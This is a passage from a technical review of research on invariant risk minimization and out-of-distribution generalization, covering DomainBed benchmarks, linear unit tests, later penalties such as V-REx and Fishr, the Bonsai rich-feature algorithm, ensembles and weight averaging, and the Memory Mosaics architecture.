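In the Colored MNIST comparison, Arjovsky and colleagues gave IRM an advantage by choosing IRMv1's settings partly for their accuracy on the test environment, as Kamath and colleagues note, while setting ERM's arbitrarily. Someone who needs a model for an unseen hospital has no data from that hospital with which to choose settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four authors, made this problem central to their next paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

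Their test suite, DomainBed, first appeared with nine algorithms and seven image datasets. Two of the datasets are variants of MNIST, with coloured or rotated digits. The other five (PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet) contain more natural variation, such as the same kinds of object in photographs and cartoons. For each dataset they held out one domain, trained on the rest and repeated this for every domain. Each algorithm got 20 random choices of settings, and they ran the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. They compared three rules for choosing among the 20:

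| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The Colored MNIST scores are averages over three tests, each using a different environment as the test domain, so they differ from those in the 2019 paper. IRM's large advantage on Colored MNIST appears only when the experimenter can consult the test domain. That dataset also accounts for IRM's small overall lead in the last row, since IRM averages almost two points less than ERM on the other six. None of the eight alternatives beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule.

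ERM's strength came partly from better engineering. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used larger networks than most earlier studies, varied the training images by cropping and recolouring them, and tuned the settings carefully. Their ERM beat the best published averages on the four datasets where they made the comparison. They did not conclude that this refuted earlier work, since other methods might improve with the same care.

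Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted DomainBed's datasets. They saw little reason to expect a network trained only on photographs to recognize cartoons, since anyone who needed a cartoon classifier would label some cartoons. They suggested medical images from different hospitals and driving in different cities as better tests. They also observed that outside Colored MNIST, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how image and label are related. Bottou had already conceded this limit in 2019. DomainBed is therefore strong evidence that IRM doesn't help on the standard image benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about problems where a misleading pattern does change from place to place.

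Arjovsky was addressing this gap in 2021 when he complained about missing benchmarks. In the conversation that Imbue summarizes, he said there were many anecdotal reports of failures in deployed systems that affect people daily. He wanted those problems in a form he could use to test algorithms.

Earlier that year he, Bottou and Lopez-Paz had published much simpler tests with Aubin and Słowik in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin et al., 2021). They set three small problems, each with five reliable inputs and five spurious ones, and made a second version of each by mixing the inputs together. In the test data they shuffled the spurious inputs among the examples, so a model gained nothing by using them.

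With three environments, IRMv1 came close to the ideal result only on the regression problem taken from the 2019 paper. The second problem imitates the task of telling cows from camels, with the animal's features scaled down to a hundredth of the background's. Using such small features requires very large weights, which gradient descent is slow to find. IRMv1's error there was between 42% and 50%, slightly worse than ERM's, although perfect classification was possible. On the third problem, where the spurious inputs separate the classes more widely than the reliable ones do, IRMv1's error was 48% to 49%, close to chance.

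On the third problem, IRMv1 approached the ideal once there were about six environments for the five spurious inputs, the threshold Rosenfeld and colleagues had derived. On the cow problem, ERM stayed ahead of IRMv1 even with more environments. No method in the study passed all the tests, and the problems were so small that messy data or large networks could not explain the failures.

### What later methods kept and changed

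In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues at IBM kept IRM's definition but replaced its optimization. Their method, IRM Games, gives each environment its own classifier and uses the average of the classifiers to make predictions. Training adjusts the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the error in its own environment. If a different average would work better in one environment, changing that environment's classifier could produce it, so training can settle only when the average is optimal for every environment at once. This is the IRM condition, and the proof also covers many nonlinear classifiers.

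On Colored MNIST, one version of the game scored 59.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points over ten runs, while IRM scored 62.8% with a standard deviation of 9.6. A second version scored 70.2% on a similar dataset of clothing images, where IRM scored 55.3%. But during training, the model oscillates between relying on colour and ignoring it. Ahuja and colleagues stop training when accuracy on the training data is low, using a threshold they set by looking at the accuracy curve, so the method still depends on someone knowing that lower training accuracy indicates a better model here.

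V-REx, which David Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps IRM's labelled environments but changes the added penalty to one on differences in the size of the error between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that this relies on a stronger kind of invariance than IRM does, and they extend their negative results to it. V-REx can therefore penalize a correct predictor, as it would in the 2019 paper's first example, where the correct predictor has twice the error in one environment as in the other.

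Fishr, by Alexandre Ramé, Corentin Dancette and Matthieu Cord (2021), compares gradients, which are used to update a network's parameters during training. It encourages the variance of the gradients across examples to be the same in every environment. Ramé, Cord and Kartik Ahuja, the first author of the IRM Games paper, later wrote *Model Ratatouille* with Bottou, Lopez-Paz and others. Because this collaboration came afterwards, it shows that the group drew in people who had worked on its ideas, but not that it directed their earlier work.

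Some later papers reused methods, tests or code from earlier ones, which is more concrete evidence of influence than a citation. Creager and colleagues built their search for environments on the IRMv1 penalty. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) uses four of the six linear unit tests and takes its baseline implementations directly from the code that Aubin and colleagues released. The example of the cow on the beach appears in many papers, but it is weak evidence of influence because Arjovsky and colleagues took it from earlier work on recognizing animals in unfamiliar places.

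Norman and Meir (2025), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective*, look for invariance in data without class labels. With no labels to predict, they require the features themselves to have the same distribution in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues had rejected this condition for prediction in the original work on invariant risk minimization, but it makes more sense for Norman and Meir's purposes, which include generating images with the same content in a different setting.

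### How the methods compare now

Norman and Meir describe a theory that is still unsettled. A 2022 result shows that models that fit their training data perfectly, as large networks often do, cannot also be invariant, and several groups have designed new penalties for such networks. A 2023 result shows that IRM's objective leads to robust solutions under suitable assumptions. Norman and Meir's own experiments use altered MNIST digits and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. So four years after Arjovsky's complaint, work on invariance still relied heavily on artificial shifts.

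How far other methods beat ERM depends on what the test measures. DomainBed gives little reason to prefer an invariance penalty for average accuracy on an unseen image domain. Environment labels can help a great deal, though, when the test measures accuracy on a rare group that already occurs in the training data. In experiments by Pezeshki and colleagues, GroupDRO with human labels, which uses no invariance penalty, raised accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds from 66.4% to 86.5%, but it did no better than ERM on a set of online comments or on images with altered backgrounds. IRM's clearest successes are still on data that researchers built to contain a misleading pattern. Even there, the result depends on how the network is initialized, a problem that Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou took up in 2022.

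## Rich features: the work with Jianyu Zhang

Researchers who use an invariance penalty usually train the network with ERM before switching the penalty on. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, measured how much the results depend on this warm-up. They tested nine methods, including IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr, on Colored MNIST, each with five penalty strengths. All nine failed at every strength without a warm-up. The better methods worked after one, but their accuracy varied erratically with its length, and too long a warm-up could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. Although the researchers chose the penalty strength and the stopping point using the test results, no method matched the 72.1% accuracy of a network trained on images without colour.

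In a second experiment, the researchers started with a network that had already learned the right solution, which was to use only the digits' shapes. They continued training it on the coloured images with six of the methods, using the largest penalty in each method's range. The network began to rely more on colour and its test accuracy fell, whereas an effective penalty would have kept it relying on shape.

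A penalty strong enough to enforce invariance is hard to optimize, and a weaker one doesn't enforce it. Zhang and colleagues call this the optimization-generalization dilemma. They acknowledge that the false solutions Kamath and colleagues had found, which a stronger penalty would not remove, could also explain the second experiment.

### Bonsai

Their remedy was to give the network a stock of useful features before any penalty applies. They named the algorithm Bonsai, after the trees that growers keep small by trimming, because it obstructs learning in order to make it more varied. It works as follows:

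1. Train a first network with ERM on all the training data.
2. Split the training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network from scratch to minimize the larger of its average errors on the two groups. The first network's features are not enough for this, so the second has to find others.
4. If more rounds are wanted, split the data again using the second network's mistakes and train a third network on all the groups so far.
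5. Train one final network to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier ones, with a separate linear output for each. Its shared representation then has to support every one of them.

Colored MNIST shows why the third step works. Suppose the first network uses only colour. Colour then gives the right label for every example in one group and the wrong label for every example in the other, so no rule based on colour can do better than 50% in both groups. Shape gives the right label 75% of the time in each group. The second network therefore learns shape, and the final network represents both colour and shape.

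The table gives test accuracy on Colored MNIST after two rounds of Bonsai. In the last column the representation is frozen, so only the final linear layer can change.

| Method | Random start | ERM warm-up | Bonsai start | Frozen Bonsai features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| V-REx | 53.1% | 69.3% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| ERM | 27.3% | 27.3% | 43.4% | 35.6% |

Bonsai beats a well-chosen warm-up by only about a point. Its main advantage is that nobody has to guess how long the warm-up should be, although the researchers still used test data to choose the penalty strength.

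Bonsai also works when the noise is changed so that shape predicts the labels better than colour, the case in which Creager and colleagues' search for environments had failed. Another method that relies on the second-easiest pattern fell from 70.9% to 51.0% after this change. IRMv1 on frozen Bonsai features reached 80.3%, because it could still use both patterns.

A more realistic test was Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. Three hospitals supplied the training data and a fourth supplied the test data. With settings chosen using only the training hospitals, ERM scored 66.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points over five runs. On frozen Bonsai features, it scored 78.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, which was about five points better than comparable published results.

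The first two networks scored only 66.6% and 73.2% on their own, so the gain came from combining their features. But a third network scored 61.8%, and including its features cut the combined result to 72.9%, so the number of rounds is another setting to choose.

### Rich or invariant?

IRM is meant to discard colour to produce an invariant representation, while Bonsai deliberately keeps it to produce a rich one. A single representation can't do both, but the two ideas can be applied in sequence, with Bonsai collecting the features and a penalty then selecting among them.

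Whether the second step is necessary depends on the data. It is essential on Colored MNIST, where ERM scores 35.6% and IRMv1 scores 69.9% with the same frozen features. It makes almost no difference on Camelyon17, where ERM scores 78.2% and IRMv1 scores 78.0%. In his thesis, Zhang concludes from the Camelyon17 results that rich features, not the penalties, matter in invariant learning. That is too general, because his Colored MNIST results show that rich features without a penalty can fail badly. A more defensible reading is that a penalty matters when a misleading feature predicts better than the reliable ones in every training environment.

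Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski argued in early 2022 that ERM may already learn all the features that OOD generalization needs, which would make the first step unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues replied that when they froze ERM's features on Camelyon17 and trained a new final layer with IRMv1, accuracy was still only about 70%. This shows that the usual training methods could not find a good classifier on top of those features, but it doesn't rule out that one exists, since the new layer was trained on the same three hospitals.

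### Why one training run keeps too little

If ERM does so well once it has the right features, why doesn't it find them itself? Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, gave a theoretical answer. They define a feature as a function that turns an input into a number, and a representation Φ as a set of features. Let C(Φ; P) be the lowest average loss that a linear classifier can reach with Φ on data from a distribution P. Then Φ₁ contains information not present in Φ₂ if adding its features lowers that loss:

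C(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂; P) < C(Φ₂; P)

"Information" here means only what a linear classifier can use. The raw pixels contain all the information in the everyday sense, but a linear classifier can do little with them.

Two networks can both reach the lowest possible loss on the training distribution P with quite different features. Pooling their features can't raise the loss on P, because a linear classifier can give the extra features zero weight. It can't lower the loss either, because each network had already reached the minimum. So on P, neither network contains information that the other lacks, and they are interchangeable. On a new distribution Q, pooling may lower the loss, because neither network minimized it there.

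As an invented example, suppose every cow in the training photographs has horns and every camel has a hump. One network learns to detect horns and another learns to detect humps. Both classify the training photographs perfectly, so combining them gains nothing there. When hornless cows appear, the first network misclassifies them as camels, while the second still classifies them correctly. Given both detectors and a few labelled pictures of the new cows, a linear classifier can learn to rely on the hump, which it can't do with the horn detector alone.

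A single training run need not produce both detectors, because once one of them is perfect, the other can't reduce the error. Standard techniques such as weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, can also remove a feature that looks redundant. Zhang and Bottou tested the effect of weight decay with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. They trained a network on one set, froze its representation and trained a new linear classifier on the other set.

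| Task | No weight decay | Slight weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-100, using CIFAR-10 features | 49.7% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.4% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-100 features | 78.9% | 75.9% |

Someone who looked only at CIFAR-10 would choose weight decay for its 3.5 extra points, and would lose more than 20 points on CIFAR-100. From CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the loss is only three points, probably because telling 100 categories apart already takes many features. The result comes from one type of network and one strength of weight decay, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common such large losses are.

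Training a new classifier on labelled pictures from the new task also changes the problem, because IRM was meant for an unseen environment with no labels. Much of the evidence for rich features comes from this easier setting, where training can use the new task's labels to select features instead of relying on the invariance penalty, as IRM was supposed to do.

### Joining separately trained networks

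If separate runs find different features, the simplest way to collect them is to train the same network several times and join the representations. Zhang and Bottou did this with ResNet-50, a standard image network, which they trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. Between runs they changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then trained linear classifiers on the joined features to recognize the plants and animals in iNaturalist.

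| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% |
| One wider ResNet-50 | 94 million | 77.6% | 37.3% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained as one network | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% |
| Ten ResNet-50s trained separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% |

Going from one network to ten adds less than 3 points on the original task and nearly 12 on the new one. Size doesn't explain this, since the wider network has as many parameters as the four separate ones and does no better on iNaturalist than a single ResNet-50. When the four were trained as one network, most of its performance came from a single component, and some components were as much as 73 points less accurate than others.

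Another experiment suggests that a single training run finds many features but doesn't keep them. Zhang and Bottou saved five snapshots of a network during one run and joined their representations. On tasks with only one or five examples per category, the joined representations did about as well as those of five separately trained networks and clearly better than the best single snapshot.

The drawback is that ten networks take ten times as much computation, both to train and for every prediction. Compressing them into one network loses some of the benefit. On Camelyon17, twenty joined networks scored 76.5% and a single network trained to imitate them scored 73.2%, while Bonsai reached 78.2% with far fewer training runs. When Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned the joined network as a whole (trained it further on the new task), it performed poorly, which they attribute to training impoverishing the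 features again. Fine-tuning each network separately and then joining them worked much better.

### Cheaper methods for pre-trained networks

Many users now fine-tune a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset. *Model Ratatouille*, by Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues including Zhang, Bottou and Lopez-Paz (2022), presents a way to reuse the many fine-tuned versions of the same network that people share online. The method takes several copies of a pre-trained network, each already fine-tuned on a different auxiliary task, and fine-tunes every copy on the target task. It then averages the copies' corresponding weights to get a single network.

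Averaging the copies' weights works because they all start from the same pretrained network, fine-tuning doesn't take them far from it, and they begin the last stage with the same final layer. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a network that doesn't work.

On DomainBed's five more natural datasets, the method averaged 68.1%, compared with 65.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Most of that gain comes from averaging, which gave 67.6% even without auxiliary tasks. The method uses 20 fine-tuning runs, as many as DomainBed's usual search for good settings, so it requires no extra training if the auxiliary versions already exist. It produces a single network. Averaging the predictions of the 20 separate networks instead takes 20 times the computation per prediction and scored slightly lower, at 67.8%.

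Averaging failed when one of the auxiliary tasks used microscope images of cells and the target was Camelyon17 or wildlife photographs. Ramé and colleagues suggest that either the auxiliary task or the target must resemble the original training data for averaging to work.

Zhang and Bottou's next method needs only one fine-tuning run. It uses dropout, an old technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Zhang's thesis describes fine-tuning with a dropout rate of 90% on the last layer before the classifier. With only a tenth of those units available at each step, the classifier can't depend on a few features and has to learn to use others that are normally redundant.

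This raised ResNet-50's average on four DomainBed datasets from 72.0% to 74.0%. The best result from averaging weights or predictions was 72.9%, although the comparison did not include Ratatouille's recycling of auxiliary tasks. The gain was smaller for a vision transformer, a larger network, which went from 70.5% to 71.4%.

Such heavy dropout can only bring out features that the network already has. When Zhang trained a network from scratch, dropout rates above 50% hurt performance. The benefit also depended on the original training. Dropout added 2.0 points to a ResNet-50 whose makers had varied its training images heavily, but only 0.6 to one trained with a simpler procedure. Even without dropout, the first network scored 2.0 points higher than the second.

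The available methods for training from scratch still take a lot of computation. Zhang counts Bonsai among them, as well as a 2023 method from outside the group by Chen and colleagues, who took up the idea. He refers readers to the paper by Chen and colleagues for tests on more real-world tasks.

### From new data to new tasks

By 2025 Zhang's aim had widened. His thesis is about systems that can learn a wide range of new tasks quickly, from few examples and with little help from their designers. He compares rich features to a large toolbox and adds two principles. The features should be organized so that a new task involves only a few of them, and the system should learn while it is in use, without retraining, which he calls inference-time learning.

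Memory Mosaics, the architecture he developed for this purpose, consists of many small memories. Each one stores pairs of vectors as it reads a sequence. The key k summarizes what has just happened, and the value v describes what came next. To make a prediction, a memory compares the current key with the stored ones and returns a weighted average of the stored values, in which the weight of pair i is proportional to

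exp(β k·kᵢ)

The constant β controls how close a match has to be. This matching is very similar to the attention mechanism in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Training determines what each memory records and how it compares keys, but the memories start empty with each new sequence, so their contents come from that sequence.

Zhang uses the example of a planet with three moons to explain why several memories help. The moons complete their orbits in 5, 7 and 9 days. An astronomer who records all three positions in one table must wait 315 days before the whole pattern repeats. With a separate table for each moon, 9 days are enough, and the astronomer can then predict combinations nobody has seen. Zhang trained a network with three memories and only 54 parameters on this problem. It learned to treat the moons separately, and its predictions became accurate as soon as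 the slowest moon had completed one orbit.

He also compared Memory Mosaics with a transformer the size of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. He trained both on simple children's stories, where deep versions of the two performed equally well. He then tested them on articles from Simple English Wikipedia. The transformer stopped improving after 100 to 150 tokens (words or pieces of words). Memory Mosaics was clearly ahead from about the 50th token, which suggests that it adapted better to the unfamiliar text. But both models predicted the articles badly, with a loss above 7, compared with less than 2 on the stories. The experiment did not vary how rich the models' features were, so it can't show whether rich features contributed to the advantage.

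Zhang later trained a version with 9.9 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Across 19 standard language benchmarks, it averaged 52.1% and a comparable transformer averaged 53.6%. After further training on longer texts, both averaged 52.2%. Zhang thinks these benchmarks mainly test knowledge stored during training, and reports that the new version beats transformers by more than 10% at learning new tasks while in use.
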